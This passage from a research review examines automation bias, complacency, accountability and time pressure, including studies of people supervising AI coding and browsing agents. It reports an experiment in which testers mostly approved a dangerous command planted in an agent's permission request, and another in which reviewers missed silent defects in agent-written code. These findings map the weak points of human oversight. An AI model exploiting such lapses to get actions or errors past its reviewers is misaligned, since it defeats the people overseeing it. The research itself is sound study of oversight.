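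When the receivers could not punish anyone, 17% of the 35 dictators delegated the choice, compared with 56% of 36 dictators when the receivers could. When punishment was possible, dictators who delegated earned an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair division and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, receivers continued to punish mainly the second player even as they gained experience, and the share of dictators who delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

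In another version, the dictator could delegate to a computerised die instead of a person. The die gave the unfair division 40% of the time, the same rate at which the second players had chosen it. The table shows how many points receivers took from the dictator after an unfair division.

| Who the dictator could delegate to | Dictator chose the unfair division | Delegate chose it |
|---|---|---|
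| Another person | 4.27 | 1.31 |
| A die | 4.64 | 2.98 |

Delegating to a person spared the dictator 69% of the punishment, and delegating to the die spared him 36%, about half as much, even though nobody could reasonably blame a die. Fewer dictators delegated to the die (39%) than to a person (56%), but with only 33 and 36 dictators, this difference could be due to chance.

An AI is not a die, because it can be better or worse than the person who relies on it and can give reasons for its advice. Bartling and Fischbacher propose a rule for dividing responsibility that helps show why this matters. Each person's share depends on how far their action raised the probability of the bad outcome, and chance gets no share. Suppose observers think there is a 10% chance of a wrecked generator before an operator acts. She leaves the decision to a delegate that they expect to be wrong 20% of the time,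 and the generator is wrecked. Her decision to delegate raised the probability from 10% to 20%, and the delegate's mistake raised it from 20% to 100%. Her share is:

(20 − 10) ÷ (100 − 10) = 11%

If the delegate is a colleague, he is responsible for the other 89%. If it is a machine and observers regard it like a die, it gets no share, so the operator is responsible for everything. But if observers expect the machine to be wrong only 5% of the time, leaving the decision to it lowered the probability of an accident, and the operator is not responsible at all. Under this rule, an operator who relies on an accurate machine is not held responsible because relying on it was sensible, whether or not anyone thinks a machine can be responsible.

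The rule also implies that an operator who overrides an accurate machine risks taking all the blame. If the generator is then wrecked, she alone raised the probability of the accident. Doctors who prescribe against NarxCare's recommendations are in a similar position. This reason to follow the machine should matter most to people who badly want to avoid blame.

This is a prediction, because none of the observers in these experiments judged someone who had followed or overridden a machine's advice. Observers outside the lab may also blame the company that built the machine or the manager who bought it, and the dictator game has no counterpart to either.

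### Letting an AI decide

People do not seem to insist on having a human decide for them. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) report three experiments with 841 participants in total. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between a human expert and an algorithm. For each, the researchers varied the expected profit (3% or 21%) and whether the participant kept the final say. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, not significantly different from the midpoint of 4.

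Across the three experiments, which also covered dating, participants weighed control over the decision against the benefits, and the balance depended on the topic. Most people therefore dislike losing control but may accept it for a better result. A habitual buckpasser might welcome losing control and choose the automatic option even when the result is worse. Schaap and colleagues did not test this, and their investors risked only their own imaginary money, so they had nobody else to answer to.

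Accepting a machine's decision is different from holding the machine responsible for it. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), Cummings argued that a decision aid can weaken its users' sense of moral agency and responsibility, particularly if they see it as a legitimate authority. She was writing mainly about military systems, where the decision may be whether to fire a weapon.

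Some experimental evidence links holding an AI responsible with following its mistakes. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first judgement, saw an AI's answer and then made a final judgement. About half also saw an explanation of how the car's features had affected the AI's answer. The AI was 98% accurate in testing, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce clear mistakes. They counted how often participants abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong answer from the AI, and how often they corrected a wrong judgement by following the AI.

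The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Other things being equal, people who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes of mind. But they also trusted its competence more and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful changes. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable pattern for helpful changes. An explanation may therefore help people spot mistakes while also making the AI seem more like a colleague who can take responsibility for them.

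The evidence about responsibility is weaker than the evidence about explanations. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they measured responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so participants may have held the AI responsible because they had often switched to its answer. Perceived transparency, trust and responsibility were also strongly correlated, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. Nobody was going to blame participants for misjudging the price of a car, so the result has more to do with private feelings of responsibility than with blame.

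### Making people answerable

If people check less when they can pass responsibility to a machine, holding them accountable should make them check more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 by varying what participants in a flight simulation were accountable for. According to *Check the box!*, those accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and showed less automation bias.

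*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* also reports a benefit of accountability. Fifty-two students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors than those with the better one, except when they were held accountable. With about 13 people in each of the four conditions, this result is only suggestive.

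*Check the box!* (2023) did not find the same benefit in a personnel-selection experiment. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters and picked five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. An AI dashboard rated the applicants. For each job, it overrated two who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose degree it had failed to recognize. Participants could discover these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages. The researchers told one group that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. This group checked the ratings no more than a control group given only basic instructions. Another group, which was warned that such systems make errors, scored higher on measures of checking.

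The instruction about responsibility may have changed what people said more than what they felt. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement with the statement that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law. The responsibility group averaged 3.50 out of 5 and the control group 2.64. But the statement combines checking, feeling responsible and a law that only one group had read about, so it is a poor measure of how responsible people felt.

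An experiment with professional pilots suggests that feeling accountable matters more than being told one is accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that imposing accountability on pilots had no significant effect on their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and some other trait, such as carefulness, may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check more. Professional pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can add little.

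People's expectations of what checking will find may also matter. Participants in Skitka's simulator studies usually knew to trust the gauges over the aid, so they had a sure way to avoid mistakes. The responsible recruiters had a duty to check but no warning that the dashboard made mistakes. Skitka found a similar contrast in a simulator experiment with 144 students. Telling them they must verify every directive did not significantly reduce commission errors, which averaged 3.31 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Students who also learned how people over-rely on automation and which errors result averaged 2.59. None of this training affected omission errors.

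The recruitment study may also have been too small. With about 31 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Together, these experiments suggest that accountability can increase checking when people are answerable for being right and know how the machine might be wrong, but that reminding them of a duty is not enough.

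Accountability may give a habitual buckpasser a reason to check the machine's advice, but it may also make the decision more threatening, and the threat of punishment more than tripled delegation in the dictator game. Which effect is stronger should depend on what she is answerable for. She can't avoid blame by accepting a wrong recommendation if her supervisor will ask why she accepted it. But if the supervisor will ask only why she ignored the machine, accountability gives her another reason to click "accept".

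### Passing the buck to a colleague

In many control rooms and cockpits, the operator works with a colleague who can catch mistakes the operator misses. But the operator may also leave the checking to the colleague. In the experiment with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone. She told both members of each pair that they were responsible for monitoring. One member, the pilot, tracked the target and pressed all the buttons. The other, the co-pilot, helped to monitor and did multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

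Pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large, but not one of half an event.

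Two people rarely miss things independently, since an event that is hard for one to see is usually hard for the other. The co-pilot was also busy with arithmetic, and both people may have tried less hard because someone else was monitoring too. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989) in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone. She also mentions a companion NASA study in which automation bias persisted among two-person crews of professional pilots, though the study had no solo pilots for comparison.

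Buckpassing could make this worse, because each member of a pair can leave decisions to someone with real authority. A co-pilot who dislikes responsibility can tell himself that the pilot presses the buttons, and a pilot who dislikes it can assume the co-pilot has checked. Or a buckpassing pilot might turn to the co-pilot instead of the aid. Skitka counted errors only for the pair as a whole and did not measure decision style, so her results cannot show whether either happened.

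## Missed failures during long monitoring

A pilot can leave a decision to the co-pilot only if one of them knows there is something to decide. In many failures, neither notices a problem. For example, a sensor sticks at a normal reading, no alarm sounds, and both carry on. Researchers have studied these omission errors since the early 1990s and attribute them more to problems of attention than to a wish to avoid decisions.

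### What a reliable alarm does to checking

Checking a machine takes time, and the better the machine is, the less often a check finds anything. A check is worth making if:

Chance of a silent fault × chance of noticing it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pump develops a fault once every 100 hours of running and its alarm reports 90% of these faults. The alarm then misses one fault every 1,000 hours. An operator who glances at the gauge for five seconds every five minutes makes 12,000 glances, or nearly 17 hours of looking, for each missed fault she could find. If the alarm reports 99% of faults, she spends 167 hours looking for each one, and if she works 220 eight-hour shifts a year, a missed fault will occur on her shifts about once every six years.

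Spending an average of 167 hours looking for a fault may still be worthwhile if missing it would wreck the generating unit. But the operator sees only one shift after another in which the gauge is normal and something else on the desk needs her attention.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, centres on attention. Its account starts with conditions that exist before anything goes wrong: how reliable and consistent the system is, how many other tasks the operator has, and how inclined she is to leave machines unwatched. When the system is dependable and she has plenty of other work, she looks at the raw readings less often, or looks without taking them in. She gradually comes to rely on the system's reports for what she knows about the plant.

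When an operator checks an automated system less closely, usually nothing goes wrong, because the system is right. She learns that she can check less, and her attention drifts further. If she catches an error, she goes back to checking, at least for a while. Harm comes when the system fails while she is hardly checking. If it gives no alert, she misses the problem (an omission error), and if it recommends the wrong action, she may follow it (a commission error). Parasuraman and Manzey therefore saw complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift in attention.

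Not everyone accepts this. Romeo and Conti note that Wickens and colleagues (2015) emphasise that complacency and automation bias have different causes and arise in different situations. They also attribute some automation bias to how people decide, not just to where they look. If attention explains both kinds of error, a questionnaire about decision styles can add little to the explanation of either. But if commission errors also depend on how people decide, a decision style could affect them without much changing omission errors.

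### Experiments in simulated flight

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of complacency. Over four 30-minute sessions, 40 people did a manual tracking task and managed fuel in a flight simulation. An automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant at either a high or a low level, while for others it switched between the two every ten minutes.

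After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one with variable reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable, so having other tasks partly caused the missed failures.

The researchers emphasise the difference between constant and variable reliability, rather than between high and low. This is hard to explain by the value of checking alone, since people should keep checking a routine that is always poor. It fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account better, because a routine that gets worse every 20 minutes keeps giving people new evidence that it can fail.

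In Skitka's experiment with 80 students, those with the automated aid missed far more of the unannounced events than those without it, but they don't seem to have shifted their attention to their other task, tracking a target with a joystick. They did not track the target significantly better than the students without the aid, and they reported putting in as much effort. They may have shifted their attention from the gauges to the corner of the screen where the aid's messages appeared, but Skitka did not measure where anyone looked.

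These students missed many of the events the aid did not announce, even though they underrated it. Afterwards they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. Someone who thinks an aid misses nearly one event in five has good reason to watch the gauges, so the students had not simply trusted it too much. Those who thought it gave more wrong directives did make fewer errors, but the correlations were moderate (−.35 for omission and −.44 for commission).

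In a simulator study, Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced airline pilots were more susceptible to omission errors. Experienced pilots have sat through more flights on which the automation worked, so they have had more of the kind of learning that Parasuraman and Manzey describe.

Later work also qualified the finding that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do. According to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Romeo and Conti discuss, automation bias also occurs in people doing a single task. Mental load matters more than the number of tasks, especially how hard it is to verify that the machine is working correctly. A person can check a gauge at a glance, but checking a long prescription or a computer program can take all their attention even if they have no other work.

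### The effort of watching

Monitors can also miss signals when they have no machine to rely on, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare events. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) studied how sustained attention declines over time, an effect called the "vigilance decrement", in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. Sixty-four students played quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Every three seconds, they saw a picture of a part for a fifth of a second. In one picture out of 20, a dot was half a centimetre out of place, which meant the part was damaged.

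Half the students pressed a key when they saw a damaged part. The other half pressed it for every good part and did not press it for damaged ones. Robertson and colleagues had devised this second version to make people respond mindlessly, because they thought monitors miss signals when repetition makes them withdraw their attention from the task.

Detection fell over the 50 minutes in both groups, but less in the group given the version designed to produce mindlessness. Time on watch explained about 1% of the variation in detections in that version, compared with 10% in the ordinary one. Both groups rated their workload at the upper end of a standard scale, far higher than other students rated sorting cards. They also finished more distressed, more worried and less engaged than the card sorters. These ratings suggest that the monitors were still trying, so Grier and colleagues concluded that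 monitors miss signals because sustained attention uses up a limited capacity.

The card sorters worked for only four minutes, which weakens the comparison with them, since fifty minutes of almost any dull task might leave students distressed. Only 16 people in each version rated the workload, too few to show that the two versions were equally demanding. Still, the high ratings are evidence against the old view that watching a screen is tedious but undemanding.

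Complacency and the decline in sustained attention need different remedies. Removing an operator's other tasks should help if those tasks are distracting her from the gauges, but it will not help much if she has already been staring at the gauges for an hour.

Grier and colleagues also discuss the Cognitive Failures Questionnaire, a personality questionnaire about everyday absent-mindedness that should have a better chance than the MDMQ of predicting missed signals. Robertson and colleagues found that absent-minded people did worse on the version of the monitoring task with frequent key presses. In a 1994 study by Grubb and colleagues, however, absent-minded people did as well as others on a traditional monitoring task, though they found it more demanding. Since the Cognitive Failures Questionnaire predicted detection on only one of these tasks, the MDMQ, which asks about decisions rather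 than lapses of attention, is unlikely to do better.

### Clinicians and supervisors of AI agents

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians examined knee scans for torn ligaments. With AI assistance, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two readings in 100, to automation bias, in which people let a machine's mistakes through when they are supposed to be checking its work. The AI prevented many more mistakes than it caused, but these clinicians were judging one scan at a time, not keeping a long watch.

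The results are worse for people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little help. Companies depend heavily on such supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

AI agents commonly ask the user's permission before running a command, as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To measure carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session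 and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. The testers had none of their own projects at risk in the test environment, and people guarding their own files might be more careful. Testers who got through 50 requests before the dangerous one may also have clicked through requests quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command when it came early in a session.

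In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people find mistakes that nothing points out. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic check that explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code contained a defect but passed the check. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

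One of these silent defects was in a program that added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved (61%). In 79% of these cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others. When they resolved the defect, they also spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a supervisor who judged care by activity could have misjudged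 who was being careful.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share resolved.

Visible failures seemed to make people more careful only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This is weak evidence at most, because only six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. It does match Parasuraman and Manzey's expectation that people check more after noticing an error and less after further success. Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. Participants resolved 28% of silent defects before seeing the results of their first three tasks and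 51% afterwards, although practice could also explain the improvement.

Better displays do not necessarily prevent missed failures. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts at it produced a wrong answer. The researchers later designed a display that set out each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. This study also had 12 participants, so the researchers could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy.

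Many participants in the first study wanted to leave the agent running while they did something else. This would divide their attention between tasks, as in the 1993 flight simulation where people failed to notice malfunctions.

### Nothing to pass on

Conflict theory implies that buckpassing should make little difference to most of these errors, because an operator whose screens all look normal has no decision to escape. Someone approving the fifty-first harmless-looking command has a decision to make but probably feels no conflict about it, so their approval is closer to unconflicted change than to buckpassing. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of plans and 3% of single commands. This may be partly because a plan feels like a real decision, though users may also find more to dislike in a plan.

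The study by Dissanayake and colleagues allows a rough test, although they did not measure decision style. They traced how far each person got with each silent defect, and the table shows where the 43 unsuccessful attempts ended.

| Where the attempt ended | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory check | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
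| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 cases, participants never produced evidence of the defect, so they could not have faced a hard decision about it. Someone who wanted to avoid trouble might explain away a suspicious result or leave a known defect alone, but this could account for at most the other nine cases, some of which probably reflect a lack of skill instead.

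Skitka's results are less favourable to the argument. Students who said the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The link was weaker for omission errors, as the argument predicts, but it was still substantial, and the sample was too small to show that the two links really differed. This could still fit the theory, because people can give a machine the job of watching without feeling stress, as they do when they set an alarm clock. The questionnaire item would pick up this calm off-loading as well as buckpassing.

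In interviews, participants gave more ordinary reasons than buckpassing. One said that the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need as much effort, and another had assumed that code which passed the tests was correct. Buckpassing could still explain some cases, because an avoidant person may look away to stop decisions from arising. An operator who dreads choosing between a shutdown and a wrecked pump may prefer not to know that the pump is running hot. Janis and Mann included avoiding reminders of a decision in defensive avoidance. Some of the 23 pairings of a person and a task that ended with general checks could fit this description, because rerunning an example that already works is a safe way to appear careful. In others, participants asked the agent to check its own code, which leaves the checking to the machine.

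The reply also applies only if the operator already suspects a problem. She has no reason to avoid the hot pump's gauge unless an odd noise, an earlier alarm or a previous reading has made her dread what it will show. Avoidance and complacency should therefore produce different patterns in where she looks. A complacent operator neglects the gauges that have been steady longest, because she expects to learn least from them, while an avoidant operator neglects the gauge that has recently worried her. An experimenter could test this by giving one gauge a few ambiguous readings early in the watch and using eye-tracking to see who looks at it less afterwards. If people who score high on buckpassing look at it less, the reply is right for that kind of failure. If they miss no more failures on the quiet gauges than everyone else, the original argument also holds.

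Such an experiment should also measure hypervigilance and neuroticism. People who score high on buckpassing tend to be more anxious, and an anxious person may find 50 minutes of watching more tiring. Buckpassing scores could then correlate with missed signals even if nobody was avoiding a decision.

### Questionnaires about complacency

In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale to try to measure people's tendency to leave machines unwatched. Respondents answer questions about their attitudes to everyday automation, such as cash machines and cruise control. The researchers treated high confidence in these devices as a sign that a person may monitor automation poorly. Parasuraman and Manzey later included this personal tendency among the causes of lapses in attention.

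Trusting a cash machine is very different from monitoring a reactor, and the trust may be justified. A person can trust a machine because it works and still check it when checking is their job. Merritt and colleagues therefore wrote ten new questionnaire items in 2019 and tested them on 475 people online. The answers formed two scales, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about whether people think they should monitor it. Only the monitoring scale correlated significantly with complacency (r = −.42), and people who favoured monitoring tended to be less complacent.

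That link is stronger than the correlations of about .1 typical of questionnaires on thinking style. However, the study measured complacency only by asking participants what they would do in an imagined situation, and people who have just said that they believe in monitoring machines are likely to say that they would monitor this one too. *Looks Fine to Me* shows why such answers need testing against behaviour. Participants who generally rated their checking as more thorough did not check measurably more than those who gave lower ratings. The ratings were informative only when the researchers compared the same person's tasks, because people did know when they had been more careful than usual.

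## Monitoring under time pressure

On a quiet shift, an operator may miss a failure because nothing prompts her to look. In an emergency, alarms may arrive faster than she can examine them, so examining one delays the rest. Janis and Mann described vigilance as the ideal and hypervigilance, with its hurried and anxious search, as a failure to cope. That ranking is easiest to defend when searching carefully doesn't take time away from other urgent problems.

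### Careful search with time to spare

In a laboratory study of vigilance, Keinan (1987) had 101 students solve analogy problems on a computer. Some faced a stressor they could control, some faced one they could not, and the rest faced none. The stressed students were more likely to answer before considering all the alternatives, and they scanned them less systematically. Whether they could control the stressor made no difference. Students who scanned less systematically also made more errors.

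In *Relationship of life stress and body consciousness to hypervigilant decision making*, Klein and Baradell (1993) gave Keinan's task to 61 students and studied the stress already present in their lives. More anxious students did worse. But life stress was only weakly related to the decisions or strategies of students who paid little attention to their bodily sensations, so stress does not make everyone search hurriedly.

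Keinan set no time limit, so students lost nothing by considering every alternative, but in a control room more alarms may arrive while an operator studies one thoroughly.

### More targets than time

In *Vigilant and Hypervigilant Decision Making*, Johnston, Driskell and Salas (1997) compared the two ways of searching on a busier task. They trained 90 US Navy personnel to deal with targets on a simulated radar screen, using either a careful strategy modelled on vigilance or a hurried one modelled on hypervigilance. Participants then worked under normal or high stress. The hurried group's average score was 14.60, and the careful group's was 7.85.

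The score combines two things:

Score = accuracy × number of targets attempted

The hurried group attempted about 16 targets each, and the careful group fewer than nine. Dividing each group's average score by its average number of attempts gives its overall accuracy:

Hurried: 14.60 ÷ 16 = 91%

Careful: 7.85 ÷ 9 = 87%

Because the careful group attempted fewer than nine targets, its accuracy was somewhat above 87%. The two groups were about equally accurate, but careful search nearly halved the number of targets people dealt with, so nearly all of the hurried group's advantage came from speed. These accuracy figures give more weight to people who attempted more targets, so the average of the individual accuracies could be slightly different.

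The score also treated every mistake as equally serious. By the same arithmetic, each person in the hurried group got about 1.4 targets wrong, compared with about one in the careful group. Suppose a correct target earns one point and a wrong one loses several. If the careful group attempted nine targets each, the hurried strategy stays ahead until the penalty for a mistake reaches 27 points. If they attempted 8.5, it stays ahead only until the penalty reaches nine. Whatever the exact threshold, mistaking an airliner for an attacker could easily deserve a larger penalty. Ignoring a real attacker could be just as bad, but this scoring deducts nothing for it.

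Naval teams seem to act too late more often than too early. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, studied ten teams in a simulation of a cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew tracks nearby ships and aircraft. In the Persian Gulf, such a crew may have 120 to 180 ordinary contacts on its screens at once. Observers recorded 37 cases in which teams were late to notice a suspicious contact, respond to it, bring it under close control or warn it, and only two premature warnings. The most common single error was losing track of the overall situation, which happened 33 times.

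However, a count of errors doesn't show which ones would have done the most harm. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number instead of a hostile one's, including when ordering action against a possible threat. A quick check of the number would have been worth the delay.

We can also learn little about decision styles from the radar experiment, because Johnston and colleagues assigned the strategies. A trained sailor can learn which information is safe to skip, but someone who scores high on the MDMQ's hypervigilance scale reports feeling panicky and rushed, and may miss information simply because she runs out of time. No machine gave advice in the experiment, so participants couldn't save time by deferring to one.

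### Does haste increase reliance?

Accepting a recommendation is usually quicker than checking it, so people in a hurry might rely more on machines. *Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence for this "robust" and uses it to test a new measure of reliance. If the measure works, people with one hour to finish a coding task should score higher than people with four. But one of the studies it cites, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), reports two experiments with different results.

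Participants in both experiments chose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw its advice with the puzzle, and others saw it after answering. To create time pressure, the researchers displayed clocks and recommended taking no more than 60 seconds per alien, though participants could take longer.

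In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Among those who saw the advice with the puzzle, over-reliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, not a significant difference. But people kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared, so the blocks without clocks were a poor comparison. In the second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them.

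| When the advice appeared | Over-reliance, no clocks | Over-reliance, clocks | Accuracy, no clocks | Accuracy, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | – | 66% | 51% |
| With the puzzle | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| After a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |

Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure significantly increased over-reliance on AI advice that appeared with the puzzle, but hurried people still did far better with the AI than without it. They also counted it as over-reliance when someone chose the same valid but inferior medicine as the AI, though a person with little time left may reasonably settle for a medicine that works.

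Pathologists under time pressure also gave more weight to an AI's advice, but did not accept more of its mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from the experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, half of which came with a ten-second countdown. The average weight they gave to the AI's advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. In each condition, the experts replaced a correct assessment with the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 cases.

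Those mistakes were larger under time pressure, when estimates missed the true figure by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. But the errors varied so much that, with only 19 in each condition, this difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the increase in weight may not be reliance either, because the experts had made their unaided estimates two weeks earlier, and hurried estimates probably vary more from one occasion to the next. On average, the AI made estimates more accurate with or without the countdown.

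Whether people see the AI's recommendation before or after making their own decision may explain some of the conflicting results. According to *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), time pressure may make people less likely to depart from a recommendation they see first, but also less likely to change a decision they have already made. In one experiment, people who decided first accepted the AI's later advice more often when they had more time.

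When an alarm arrives with a recommended action, the operator sees the machine's answer before forming their own. Studies that make people decide before they see the advice may therefore underestimate how much time pressure increases reliance in a control room. Their results apply better to an officer who has already judged a ship's course when her watchkeeping tool gives a different answer.

The machine's accuracy and how tight the time limit is also matter. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes research by Rice and Keller (2009) in which operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did at least as well as the aid. But *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no sign that people depended more on automation when hurried.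 That automation was only 85% reliable, and people were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to depend on it. The paper notes that the earlier studies also put people under much more time pressure.

A deadline puts pressure on a judgement only if it leaves less time than the judgement needs. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites earlier work in which people compared faces with about 60% accuracy when they saw them for a fifth of a second, and nearly 90% when they had two seconds or no limit. Without time pressure, people typically take five or six seconds. Passport officers reportedly have targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, which should leave time to compare a face with a photograph unless their other checks use it up.

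Taking longer doesn't necessarily make people better at telling good advice from bad. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who deliberated longer resisted more of an AI's wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, so they may have been less willing to follow its advice in general. Participants facing higher stakes tended to resist wrong advice less. Conflict theory predicts this for someone who has lost hope of finding a good solution, and predicts the opposite for someone who only wants to save effort. But the result was only a trend, and self-doubt could also lead people to follow an AI more when the stakes are high.

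### Are some people consistently over-reliant?

Swaroop and colleagues found that people who over-relied on the AI early in a session usually did so later too. They split participants into a more over-reliant half and a less over-reliant half, once for the first ten minutes of the second experiment and again for the last ten. The published test statistics imply that about two-thirds of people stayed in the same half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This was true with and without the clocks.

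The researchers suggest that an underlying trait may explain this consistency. But someone who finds logic puzzles hard may agree with the AI throughout a session for that reason alone. Others may settle on a way of working in the first few minutes and never reconsider it. To show that over-reliance is a trait, researchers would need to observe the same people on another day with a different task.

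None of the personality measures, which covered the Big Five traits, enjoyment of demanding thought, and performance under time pressure, significantly predicted over-reliance. If anything, people who scored higher on neuroticism over-relied less. This doesn't fit well with the idea that buckpassers over-rely because they are anxious, since buckpassing and neuroticism are correlated. However, each measure used only a few questions, so the study could have missed a real connection. The strength of any connection is also unclear because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports a correlation of −.28 for neuroticism with a p-value of .07, but a correlation of that size among about 136 people would give a p-value near .001.

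Behaviour without time pressure may also be a poor guide to behaviour under it. In the first experiment, over-reliance in the first block predicted behaviour in the next three blocks for people who began with the clocks, but not for the 41 people who began without them. This group is small, and each five-minute block contained only a handful of puzzles, so the contrast needs to be replicated. If it holds up, a questionnaire that people fill in calmly at a desk may be a poor predictor of how they will respond to real alarms.

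### Pilots with and without time

In *Beyond Recommendations*, six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover without considering its traffic, compared with one of eight without AI. This result does not show how haste affects experts, because the pilots were not in a hurry. Their destination, Hamburg, had closed about an hour before they were due to land, and they took their time comparing airports.

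The researchers had also told the pilots that the AI considered only what its table displayed, and the table did not include traffic. Of the eight pilots who received only recommendations, three set them aside and came up with their own options. Both pilots who thought of the traffic were among these three. This fits the idea that people stick with what they see first, and shows that experts can do so even with plenty of time.

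The same pilots faced a real emergency, in which a passenger appeared to have a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The AI recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. Of the 32 pilots, 31 chose it, including seven of the eight without AI. This agreement left almost no room for the AI to change anyone's choice. It also surprised the researchers, because the four pilots they consulted while designing the scenario had preferred Faro or Tenerife.

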